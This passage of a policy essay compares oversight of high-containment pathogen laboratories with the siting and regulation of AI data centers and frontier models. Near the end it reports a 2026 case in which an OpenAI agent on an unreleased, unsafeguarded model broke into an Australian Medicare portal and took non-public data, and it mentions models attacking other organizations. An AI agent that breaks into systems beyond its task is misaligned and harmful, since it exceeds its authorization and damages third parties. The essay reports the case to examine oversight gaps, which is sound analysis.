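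The sensible approach is to require the host community's consent but not treat it as sufficient. Residents could refuse a laboratory, but if they agreed, someone else would still have to decide whether the risk to distant people was acceptable. The drawback is that every additional veto makes it harder to build anything, including a laboratory in a safer place. After a refusal, the sponsor may also build elsewhere, as NIH did after Davis.

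It is also unclear who counts as the host community. The seven people who caught SARS from others in Beijing were relatives, a nurse and hospital patients. As far as Liang and colleagues could trace, none of them caught it by living near the institute. If the people likely to be exposed first should have a say, the households of laboratory workers and the staff of the nearest hospitals deserve at least as much of a say as the laboratory's neighbors.

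### Neighbors as inspectors

A more modest argument for local power is that neighbors' scrutiny benefits everyone else. Neighbors who fear for their children have a strong reason to look for mistakes in a 2,700-page assessment. Most other people who would benefit can reasonably leave it unread, because each would gain only a tiny amount of safety by reading it. On this view, it doesn't matter that neighbors represent few of the people at risk, as long as the errors they find endanger the others too.

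The National Research Council urged agencies in *Understanding Risk* (1996) to involve affected people early because they help experts ask the right questions. Anderson listed "Respect local knowledge" among his nine lessons in *Foot and Mouth Review 2007*.

Boston provides good evidence that residents acting for themselves can also greatly help people in other countries. The residents who objected to the anthrax scenario helped to get influenza and SARS studied, the diseases that mattered most to people outside Boston.

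Neighbors look hardest for the dangers that frighten them, which in Boston and Murayama were mostly work on Ebola and other BSL-4 pathogens rather than influenza. They also object for reasons that don't help anyone else. A neighbor who wants the laboratory gone will be satisfied if it moves, even if the new site is just as dangerous to the world.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because residents didn't have to find every error themselves. Their complaints led state officials to consult the National Research Council, whose specialists found the flaws in NIH's first draft. Neighbors were valuable mainly because they could force the sponsor to show its analysis to people who could check it. That requires a right to documents and to an independent review, and perhaps the power to delay, but not a permanent veto. Pressure from neighbors works only until they become content or tired, and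 it fails in a town that badly wants the laboratory. In Kansas, federal auditors and a committee that Congress had ordered DHS to consult read the risk assessment most closely.

### Adding up the laboratories

Even a perfect local decision would cover only one laboratory. Suppose, as an illustration, that a laboratory causes an outbreak on average once in 5,000 years. Over a working life of 50 years, the chance is:

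1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^50 ≈ 1%

A city council might reasonably accept a 1 percent chance in return for research and several hundred jobs. But if 100 councils approve 100 identical laboratories, the world should expect an outbreak about once in 50 years. The chance of at least one in that time, if accidents are independent, is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^(50 × 100) ≈ 63%

No council has made a mistake in its arithmetic, and nobody has agreed to the 63 percent.

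The hundredth laboratory adds the same risk as the first, one chance in 5,000 a year, but less benefit. The first laboratory that can test a drug against a new coronavirus may save a great many lives, while the hundredth mostly repeats what others can do. A council that looks only at its own laboratory will tend to credit it with the value of the whole field, because nobody has told it how much the other 99 already provide. At some point another laboratory does more harm than good, and finding that point takes a national or international count of laboratories and their purposes.

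SARS is a small real example. One worker caught the virus in a Singapore laboratory in September 2003 and another in a Taiwan laboratory that December, and neither passed it on, according to Liang and colleagues. The Beijing outbreak followed in spring 2004. Only someone watching all three places would have seen more than a single unlucky accident. The three accidents happened within about eight months, just after a worldwide epidemic had given many laboratories a reason to work with the virus. Fleck's *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* counted four laboratory-associated outbreaks after July 2003.

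Global BioLabs counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation in 2023, with 3 under construction and 15 more planned. BSL-3 laboratories are far more numerous, but there is no complete public list of them, so the world's total is uncertain. The figure of 100 is too high for working BSL-4 laboratories and much too low for high-containment laboratories in general. However, many BSL-3 laboratories study diseases such as tuberculosis that would not cause a sudden pandemic.

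Researchers have tried to estimate the danger from one especially risky kind of work, experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, began with reports to the US government of infections in BSL-3 laboratories, which came to about two for every 1,000 laboratory-years. They combined this with published estimates that an infected worker would start a widespread outbreak between 5 and 60 percent of the time:

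0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.001

Each laboratory would have a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic in each year of work. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting one. A pandemic might kill so many people that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

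Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had done such experiments, objected that the infection rate came from unrelated pathogens and from laboratories with weaker precautions. His own staff had vaccines, antiviral drugs, extra training and a quarantine plan. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he multiplied the effects of these measures together and concluded that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

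Fouchier is right that an average taken from laboratories of all kinds is a poor guide to the risk at a particularly careful one, and *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that many experts consider an escape unlikely where regulation and enforcement are strong. But 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe, and no human institution justifies that much confidence. The figure comes from multiplying many small probabilities as if the safeguards never failed together, the same error that the National Research Council found in the Kansas assessment. If someone mislabels a tube as inactivated, as may in effect have happened in Beijing, the respirator, the airlock and the quarantine plan can all become irrelevant at once.

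Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate could be too low, because laboratories may not report every infection. It also excludes ordinary research on unmodified viruses and deliberate release, so it does not measure the total risk from the world's laboratories. The estimate could instead be too high, because the chance that one infection spreads widely depends heavily on the virus and on how quickly doctors notice it, and an enhanced virus might be less dangerous in people than in ferrets.

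A single careless laboratory can account for most of the total risk, which an average across laboratories would not show. Suppose 99 of 100 laboratories each cause an outbreak once in 50,000 years, and the other causes one once in 100 years. Together they would cause an outbreak about every 83 years, and the careless laboratory would account for more than four fifths of the risk. If neighbors of the 99 safer laboratories insisted on still better filters and locks, they would reduce the world's risk very little. People living near the careless laboratory may not know that it is the dangerous one.

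## Who oversees the laboratories once they are built

Inspectors, committees and funders are responsible for finding careless laboratories, and most of their work begins after a siting dispute has ended. A site approval covers a building that may stand for fifty years, but its scientists propose new experiments every year, sometimes with pathogens that were unknown when the building was designed.

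### Who can stop an experiment

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin so dangerous that a US laboratory may hold it only if registered with the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, a branch of USDA, run the program. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General, reviewers from both agencies visit a laboratory before registering it to check that its systems work and that its documentation confirms this. The agencies can also suspend a registration later. In July 2019, CDC halted select agent work at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of problems with decontaminating wastewater.

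Registration mostly concerns whether a laboratory can hold a pathogen safely. Scientists need the program's specific permission for only a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. The program also does not regulate pathogens outside its list. Ebola virus, the original SARS virus and reconstructed 1918 influenza are on the list, but ordinary SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is not.

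NIH requires institutions that receive its funding and work with genetically modified material to have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments one at a time. The committee must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The Hamilton committee that sent back a test in March 2026 is one of these. A committee can refuse a project or demand changes, but most of its members are usually colleagues of the scientists whose work they judge.

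Funders can refuse to pay for an experiment or attach conditions to the money. In Boston, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases also helps pay to run the building. Boston University (2026) announced a five-year, $57.5 million award from the institute for operations, maintenance, training, biosafety and regulatory compliance. That comes to $11.5 million a year, which gives the institute strong influence over the laboratory. But cutting off this money as a punishment while pathogens were still in the building would be reckless, because it also pays for the safety systems.

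Boston also has a local regulator, the Boston Public Health Commission. Laboratories need its permission to do BSL-3 and BSL-4 work in the city, and it can review individual projects. BSL-3 research on Albany Street had begun by 2014, and the commission gave its final approval for BSL-4 work in December 2017. Samples of Ebola and Marburg viruses arrived the following year.

The commission promised to watch the laboratory closely and to be open about safety breaches, according to Contagion's *As Ebola Research Comes to Boston, Scientists Weigh Risks*. Lynn Klotz, a scientist who had advised the laboratory's opponents, conceded that its procedures were probably as good as they could be, but he intended to hold the commission to its promise. Ronald Corley, then the laboratory's director, told the magazine that the risk assessment had shown "the only potential risk is to the scientists" doing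 the work. NIH, however, had found that the main danger to the public was a scientist going home infected, which also worried Klotz. He considered influenza much more dangerous than Ebola.

| Who | What brings work under their control | Can they stop one experiment? | Can they stop a whole laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City planners | A new building | No | Only before construction |
| Federal Select Agent Program | A listed pathogen or toxin | Only a few kinds | Yes, for listed agents |
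| Biosafety committee | Genetic modification, where NIH money is involved | Yes | No |
| Federal funder | Its own money | It can refuse to pay | It can refuse to pay |
| Boston Public Health Commission | BSL-3 or BSL-4 work in Boston | Yes | Yes |

In 2022, an experiment in Boston had all the approvals it needed but still surprised a federal agency that thought it should have been consulted.

### The hybrid coronavirus

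In October 2022, scientists at the Boston laboratory posted a draft study of a virus they had made by combining the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the rest of a SARS-CoV-2 strain from early 2020. The spike attaches the virus to human cells, and many antibodies from vaccines or past infections recognize it. Omicron usually caused milder illness than earlier strains, and the scientists wanted to know whether its spike was the reason.

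The scientists tested the viruses in mice that are unusually vulnerable to COVID-19. The early strain killed all the infected mice, the hybrid killed 80 percent, and Omicron killed none. They concluded that Omicron's mildness came mostly from other parts of the virus. The hybrid's death rate in these mice is a poor guide to how many people it would kill, because the early strain killed every mouse but only a small minority of the people it infected.

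Newspapers reported that the university had made a deadlier virus. The hybrid was much deadlier to mice than Omicron, but less deadly than the early strain, which supplied most of it. Deaths in mice also don't show how dangerous it would have been to the public. By 2022 most people had some immunity to the early strain, and Omicron's spike was much better at evading that immunity. A virus that combined this ability with some of the early strain's severity could have been worse for people than either parent, but nobody showed that the hybrid would have been, or that it would have spread as well as Omicron.

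The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the research, which the scientists did at BSL-3. But Emily Erbelding, an official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told the medical news site STAT that the scientists' grant applications had not described this experiment. She said their progress reports also had not made clear that they might be enhancing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If the institute had known, it could have considered sending the proposal to a special federal review for such work.

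The university replied that it had not been obliged to tell the institute. It said it had paid for the experiments itself and the federal money had only helped develop tools the scientists used. It also said the work was not gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, because the hybrid was less deadly in mice than the early strain.

The university's argument about funding may have been right under the rules of the time, which covered research that federal health agencies were considering paying for. But those rules were weak, because an escaped virus would be equally dangerous whoever had paid for the experiment, and it is often difficult to tell which grant paid for what in a laboratory that depends on federal money.

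During the siting dispute, residents complained that a federal agency decided where to build and that they could only comment. In 2022, local reviewers approved the experiment, and the federal agency learned of it afterwards. The commission's approval gives the laboratory's neighbors some reassurance because the commission answers to Boston, but the reviewers had no duty to represent people elsewhere.

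The earlier decisions about the building could not have covered this experiment, because the virus did not exist when NIH approved the funding in 2006 or when Saris ruled in 2013. The ban that Charles Yancey proposed in 2014 covered only BSL-4 work, so it would not have applied. The Federal Select Agent Program had no role, since neither parent virus was on its list.

### The federal policy of July 2026

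In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" and to write stricter rules. The resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026. Earlier policies had centered on a limited list of pathogens, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of scientific societies. The new policy can cover research on any biological agent, depending on what the experiment could do to the agent.

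Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two tests. First, it must aim at one of seven outcomes, achieve one, or carry a substantial risk of doing so:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
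- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the research must be able to cause serious harm to society. The definition includes epidemics that strain hospitals and trade losses in an important farm commodity, so an experiment with foot-and-mouth virus could qualify even though it would threaten few people.

The government will not fund research that meets both tests. It may fund "potential" cases, in which one of the outcomes is possible, after a review intended to keep the project from meeting both tests. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution analyze the risks and benefits. A single national board, which is supposed to be independent of the agencies that fund the work, then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

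A scientist whose federally funded project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and up to five years of future funding, which is a serious threat to a university with a $57.5 million operating award.

Much still depends on scientists judging their own work correctly. The funding agency is supposed to check every statement from scientists that their research raises no concern, but the national board may audit only up to a quarter of these statements.

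The 2022 hybrid would at least have raised questions under this policy, since it combined an older virus with a spike better at evading immunity. But if the university really paid for the experiment with its own money, the ban on federal funding would not have stopped it. The university would have had to evaluate the work and include it in an annual report to its main federal funder. The institute would have had a right to the information Erbelding thought was missing, but might have received it after the experiment was over.

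Companies and institutes that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The White House acknowledged in the policy that stopping all such research would require new legislation. This is a large gap, because a pathogen that escaped from a privately funded laboratory could spread just as far.

Scientists criticized the policy for opposite reasons. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had estimated the danger of enhanced influenza research, thought it might prove either too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought its aim was to discourage infectious disease research in general. Forty projects that the government had suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Other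 specialists warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

The tuberculosis projects suggest that a definition without a pathogen list can catch work that poses little pandemic risk. A list, however, misses whatever its writers did not think of, such as the 2022 hybrid. The new policy's second test is meant to exclude the harmless cases, but officials and scientists can easily disagree about what "could" cause serious harm. Funding agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to explain how they would apply it.

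The policy gives a laboratory's neighbors little added say in its oversight. The new institutional committees must have at least five members with scientific expertise, but the policy only encourages institutions to include local people. The national board will include specialists in fields such as microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and public health, and has no seats for host communities or people in other countries.

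### The draft biosafety policy of August 2026

The existing NIH rules for biosafety committees date from the 1970s, when scientists worried about the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms, so the rules require review based on whether work involves genetic modification. Committees must review many harmless experiments with altered cells but are not required to review work with unmodified viruses. Many institutions ask their committees to review such work anyway.

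In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace these rules. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) covers laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural pathogens, genetically modified organisms, toxins or prions. The amount of review would depend on the risk, and NIH promised less paperwork for low-risk research. An institution with any NIH funding would have to apply the policy to all its covered research, including work funded by others.

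Under that rule, Boston University could not have exempted its 2022 experiment from NIH's biosafety requirements by using its own money. But the university's committee had approved the experiment, so the rule alone would not have changed the result. It would have more effect on accidents like the one in Beijing in 2004, which involved a natural virus.

The draft policy would change little at the Kansas laboratory, because it covers only risks to human health and USDA has its own budget. It also would not cover laboratories without NIH money. NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily and invited comments until October 19, 2026. The final version would take effect six months after publication, so the old rules will still apply well into 2027.

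### The incidents at Rocky Mountain Laboratories

Events in Hamilton in 2025 and 2026 tested the oversight that residents had won in their settlement. NIH acknowledged incidents in November 2025 and February 2026, Mountain Journal reported. On February 18, the laboratory filed a required report because a worker might have been exposed to Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever virus, which is usually carried by ticks and can kill people. The worker had been wearing a damaged glove while handling laboratory mice, the Bitterroot Star (2026) reported. NIH told the Ravalli Republic that it isolated and monitored the worker in a specialized medical facility and found that no infection or actual exposure had occurred (Abell, 2026, *Hamilton lab employee exposed to Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever*).

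If that account is right, the safeguards worked after the glove failed. Someone noticed the hole, the worker went into isolation, and the public heard about it on the day the laboratory filed its report. In the Boston case, NIH had assumed that workers would notice and report nearly all such accidents. One reported case can't confirm that assumption, because nobody knows how many accidents go unreported.

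The other case arose from a border stop, not an experiment inside the building. On January 25, 2026, border officers at Detroit's airport stopped two of the laboratory's researchers returning from the Republic of Congo. In June, prosecutors charged them with conspiring to smuggle mpox virus into the United States and with lying to border agents. Houghton's *Montana scientists, others, fear federal campaign against them* reports that FBI tests found the samples were inactivated, meaning the virus could no longer infect anyone. The charges are allegations, and a dozen scientists told Houghton that any offense seemed to concern paperwork and had not endangered the public.

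The tests are good evidence that these samples could not have started an outbreak. The permits are still useful because airport officials cannot see whether a vial holds live virus. In Beijing, researchers had apparently relied on a treatment that left some of the virus alive.

A biosafety committee cannot easily detect what scientists carry through an airport. NIH responded by securing laboratory space, restricting access and checking its sample inventory, according to News From The States. It said there had been no risk to staff or the public. More than four months passed between the airport stop and the charges. A criminal investigation may justify that delay, but because of it the neighbors learned of the case long after federal officials did.

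In late May, Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana asked the health department's inspector general to investigate a whistleblower's complaint about the laboratory, according to his office's *Sheehy Calls for HHS Investigation into Alleged Misconduct by Rocky Mountain Laboratories* (2026). Some claims that spread online went further, alleging that officials had concealed accidents, but the Bitterroot Star found that these claims remained unverified. Kim Hasenkrug, who worked at the laboratory for 31 years, told Houghton that the case "sows seeds of distrust" even among people who had trusted the scientists.

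### The Kansas laboratory that could not open

The select agent program has so far kept dangerous pathogens out of the Kansas laboratory. When inspectors from the USDA Office of Inspector General visited in September 2025, neither BSL-3 nor BSL-4 work had begun. They concluded in a July 2026 report that DHS had not properly configured or commissioned the building for high-containment work with animals.

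Commissioning is the testing and documentation that show a finished building works as designed. A leak in a sealed room may not be visible, so someone has to measure the air pressure, test the alarms and record the results. The select agent program requires these records before it registers a laboratory.

DHS finished its own commissioning and sent USDA the report in July 2023. USDA had already hired outside reviewers to check the work. In October 2023 the reviewers reported no major exceptions in the design and construction, but they listed 5 items as failures, 117 as inconclusive and 57 as missing. For the inconclusive and missing items, which made up 97 percent of the 179, the documents could not show whether the systems worked.

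By September 2025, a USDA contractor had also listed 115 physical faults, many of them present in hundreds of places in the building. Sixteen could make the laboratory fail a select agent inspection. These included problems with the air supply, air pressure and room seals, which keep viruses inside. The risk estimates that DHS published before construction assumed that the building would work as designed.

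USDA had separately found 34 problems with handling animals safely. For example, some pens could not hold animals while staff cleaned them. Workers had fixed 21 of the 34 problems by the time of the visit.

Part of the explanation is a 2019 agreement between the two departments that DHS would complete and commission the building. They did not specify that the commissioning had to satisfy the select agent program, though USDA expected that it would. The departments let the agreement expire in 2022, before the building was finished. When USDA accepted the laboratory in February 2024, it knew repairs were necessary but not how many, and it thought owning the building was the quickest way to get them done.

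The inspector general put the monetary impact at $78.4 million as of April 2026:

| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Repairs and unfinished projects | 16.3 |
| New commissioning | 24.2 |
| Running laboratory space that could not do its intended research | 35.3 |
| Remaining commissioning work | 2.6 |

Almost half of this went to running unused high-containment space. USDA expects to spend more before the laboratory is fully working, and the total leaves out the value of research nobody could do.

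USDA had already missed earlier targets. In 2020 it told Congress that the laboratory would be fully operational in fiscal year 2025. In April 2024 Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack testified that the laboratory would be significantly operational by the end of the year, as Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas recalled in Salina Post's *Moran responds to negative National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility report* (2026). Moran blamed DHS for handing over an unfinished facility and called further delays intolerable.

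After the inspection, USDA agreed to three new deadlines. It would produce a timetable and cost estimate for BSL-4 by September 30, 2026, finish BSL-3 commissioning and submit the registration documents by December 31, 2026, and complete all repairs by June 15, 2027. USDA does not seem to have published the BSL-4 timetable or cost estimate, but it may still have met that deadline, because it only has to send the evidence to its own chief financial officer. The December deadline has not yet passed. USDA hopes to receive its BSL-3 registration in spring 2027 but has given no date for bringing in animals.

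The public knows even less about the laboratory's defenses against theft and intruders. The inspector general made five recommendations in an earlier audit of physical security, *USDA's Implementation of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility*, but withheld all of them from the public. As with the sealed threat assessment in Boston, residents cannot check whether anyone has acted on them.

The select agent program deserves credit for not letting an expensive and politically popular building open without proof that it was safe. But the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, which helps run the program, will also help run the Kansas laboratory, so its regulatory staff will have to judge a facility that their own agency wants to open. CDC's part in the program makes this less worrying, though CDC is also part of the federal government.

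The delay also carries risks. Against the National Research Council's advice, USDA stopped its research on Plum Island in 2025, before the Kansas laboratory could take over. Diagnostic work continues on the island, and USDA has a backup site, so the country can still test sick animals for foot-and-mouth disease. But neither Plum Island nor Kansas is currently doing the research on dangerous livestock diseases that DHS cited to justify building the new laboratory.

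## What the laboratory disputes teach about AI systems

Inspectors have kept dangerous viruses out of the finished Kansas laboratory because its records do not prove that the sealed rooms work. No American agency makes a similar check of the data centers where companies train AI models or run them for customers. A city, county or state usually has to approve a data center, and its officials mostly ask about land, electricity, water and noise, even though a model's worst harm may occur on another continent.

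### What officials decide about data centers

Texas has the country's fastest-growing data center market. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators and the grid operator to connect no more data centers until they had audited every project requesting a connection, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 percent of the requests came from data centers. Jacobs reported in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that more than 1,800 projects were waiting, so the average request was about 260 megawatts.

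Regulators had earlier asked 377 data center companies about their water and power use, and only 28 had replied. Under Abbott's order, a project that withheld information could not connect to the grid, which gave the other companies a reason to answer. Each developer had to disclose its financing, owners, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise, light and traffic. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reported that the order applied equally to AI, cloud storage and cryptocurrency mining. The order exempted data centers that generate all their own power, and IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* described private gas generators as the remaining way around it.

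In 2025 Tucson, Arizona, rejected Project Blue, a huge data center complex, after fierce opposition. *Data center opposition is about gaining some control* (Steller, 2026) recounts how the developer changed the plan, dropped the name and carried on with the same land, which stayed under the county's control instead of joining the city. Unlike Butner's refusal, which sent the animal disease laboratory to another state, Tucson's changed only which local government was in charge.

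San Francisco's dispute resembled Boston's more closely. In September 2026 city supervisor Shamann Walton said he would propose a 45-day halt to new data centers, which the city could extend by up to 220 days. He represents Bayview-Hunters Point, a working-class and largely Black district that already had five data centers in unmarked buildings. The city had approved them under rules from 2001, according to CBS News' *San Francisco supervisor seeks moratorium on new data centers*. Walton said his constituents should not have to carry such burdens again. Roxbury's residents had made a similar argument about the Albany Street laboratory.

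### Whether anyone weighed the models

None of these decisions seems to have depended on what the models could do. Texas regulators asked who owned each building, but Abbott's list had no question about what the computers inside would run. Walton spoke about the effects on his district, but a resident, Geoffrea Morris, brought up AI itself at Walton's press conference, pointing out that even the heads of AI companies were calling for a pause.

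Campaigners make this argument much more often. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* pairs a halt to construction with a ban on "superintelligence," meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 500 organizations joined the call for a national moratorium. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) promotes a "Limits to AI Act" to curb threats to humanity and nature. Other campaigners focus on the data centers themselves. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"* asks for a pause in construction until people know more about them.

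Voters seem to oppose data centers mostly because of their local effects. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reported that about 45 local measures on data centers were on the ballot in November 2026 and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. It attributed the votes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, as did Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* (2026). Common Dreams cited a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 79 percent of voters put safety ahead of innovation in AI, and majorities in both parties opposed new data centers in their communities. But someone can hold both opinions for unrelated reasons, so the poll does not show that fear of AI drives the opposition to data centers.

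Australia has come closest to linking the approval of a data center site to the danger of an AI model. In September 2026 its government proposed national standards for large data centers and conditions for companies that train advanced models in the country. These companies might have to meet minimum safety and security expectations and report incidents, according to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026). The national government would set these conditions for developers, and local councils would still handle land and planning.

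### The breach of an Australian government portal

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, assigned an AI agent, a system that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, often on the internet, to research medical spending. The agent used an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and took non-public data from it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from government emails and text messages. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

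Nobody in Australia had approved the model or the test. Officials where the computers were located had presumably never considered whether an agent might break into a foreign government's website.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed a public address for security tips. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare noticed the email a day and a half later, and the email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. By then three months had passed since the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to establish more facts first and now thought it better to report early. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue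 agents by Australian inquiry*.

Boston residents had a similar complaint about the tularemia infections, which the university disclosed months late, but their city health commission and mayor could demand answers from the operator. Australia had to rely mostly on OpenAI's cooperation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Kwon flew to Sydney and apologized, but that Sam Altman, who heads the company, declined to appear.

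The Australian government set up a task force, ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. On November 10 it announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties." The review's suggestions included a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model. Police had not opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, saying they had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

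Australia also wants AI companies to train more of their models there, which the government believes would give it greater "access and influence" over them. The idea is reasonable, since Boston's residents had influence over the Albany Street laboratory only because it was in their city. But a country that hosts the training also gains jobs and investment it may be reluctant to risk. Hosting would not have blocked the agent either, because the agent reached the portal over the internet.

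### How far the comparison holds

| | High-containment laboratory | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | In Boston and Kansas, mostly the federal government | Mostly private companies, often with tax breaks |
| What neighbors may gain | Jobs and local spending | Jobs, investment and sometimes help with power bills |
| What neighbors risk | Early exposure to an escaped pathogen, and quarantine | Higher bills, noise and pressure on water supplies |
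| How harm reaches distant people | Through infected people or animals, or lost trade | Over the internet, or through copies of the model |
| Who first assesses the danger | The sponsor and its consultants | The developer |

High-containment laboratories and AI systems are both expensive, and the organization that wants to build one usually writes the first account of its dangers. In its 2007 draft, NIH modeled Ebola but not influenza, and DHS assumed that its workers would make unusually few mistakes. An AI company also has reasons to choose assumptions that favor its own model.

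Unlike a laboratory's neighbors, people near a data center face no more danger from an AI model than anyone else with an internet connection. They have a special claim to be heard about the data center's noise and water use, but not about the model. They also have less reason to study a developer's safety documents than Boston residents had to study a risk assessment.

Model weights, the numbers that training produces, can also be copied, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. NIH expected even an earthquake to expose bystanders to very little virus, but a stolen copy of the weights is as capable as the original. Shutting down the data center would not disable the copy, just as closing a laboratory would not stop an epidemic that had already begun.

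Companies can train a model in one data center and run it in many others. If a town refuses the training site, its residents may still use the model, and some may be harmed by it. Laboratories also share pathogens, but someone has to package the samples and ship them to another suitably equipped laboratory.

AI developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after months of use, whereas Boston's planners could at least list 13 known pathogens. The difference is one of degree, because scientists also had to make the hybrid coronavirus of 2022 before they could test it.

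AI developers have one advantage over laboratories in finding past accidents, because an agent usually leaves records of what it did. A laboratory worker who does not notice a needlestick leaves no record of it, and nobody could go back and check every glove at a BSL-3 laboratory for holes. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records. Its wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

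### Safety levels modeled on biosafety levels

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy with numbered AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on biosafety levels. More dangerous models would need stricter safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them. In May 2025 it applied the third level to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed those safeguards. Laboratories take the same precaution when they keep a poorly understood relative of a dangerous virus at BSL-4.

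Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around risk reports and safety roadmaps, and weakened its promise to pause. The policy still ties safeguards to what a model can do, but it is no longer organized around numbered safety levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for dangerous abilities without numbering them like biosafety levels.

The comparison between biosafety levels and AI safety levels was flawed from the start. Biosafety levels do not rank pathogens by how far they would spread, which is why Boston's argument about BSL-4 overlooked influenza. Similarly, a safety level based on whether a model can help someone make a weapon may not predict well whether an AI agent will break into other people's computers while doing an ordinary task. Anthropic also set its own levels and could rewrite them, whereas laboratories need permission from federal regulators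 to hold pathogens classed as select agents.

### Independent review with something at stake

Outside reviewers were able to change the laboratory assessments because someone could withhold what the sponsors wanted, such as state approval in Boston or construction money in Kansas. AI companies build mostly with private money, so a legislature seeking the same effect would have to withhold permission rather than funding.

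After news that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had attacked other organizations, American AI executives met President Trump at the White House and promised to "self-police," according to Tom's Hardware. No one outside the companies has to approve a model before they train or release it.

Australia's November proposal is stronger. Companies with the most advanced models, known as "frontier AI", would have to allow independent evaluation to operate in the country, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike a planning rule in Sydney, this condition could apply to a developer that trains its models in Texas. A parliamentary committee later recommended giving evaluators "employee-like access" inside the companies. It suggested that companies training abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes,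 which are government bodies that test models, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of which companies it would cover. It has promised penalties for refusing an evaluation but has not explained what would happen to a model that did badly. Congress likewise did not specify what would follow a bad review of the Kansas laboratory, and DHS went ahead after two unfavorable ones. A company that sold nothing in Australia would have no business there to lose, though its agents could still reach Australian websites.

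Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills in the US Congress that would make permission depend more directly on review. According to Landes, the bills would restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations until a federal safety review was operating, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Both bills were still in committee in November 2026. The threshold is simple to state, but it measures the computing used to train a model, and a smaller model can be dangerous if it is good at harmful tasks.

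### A worst case that someone else chooses

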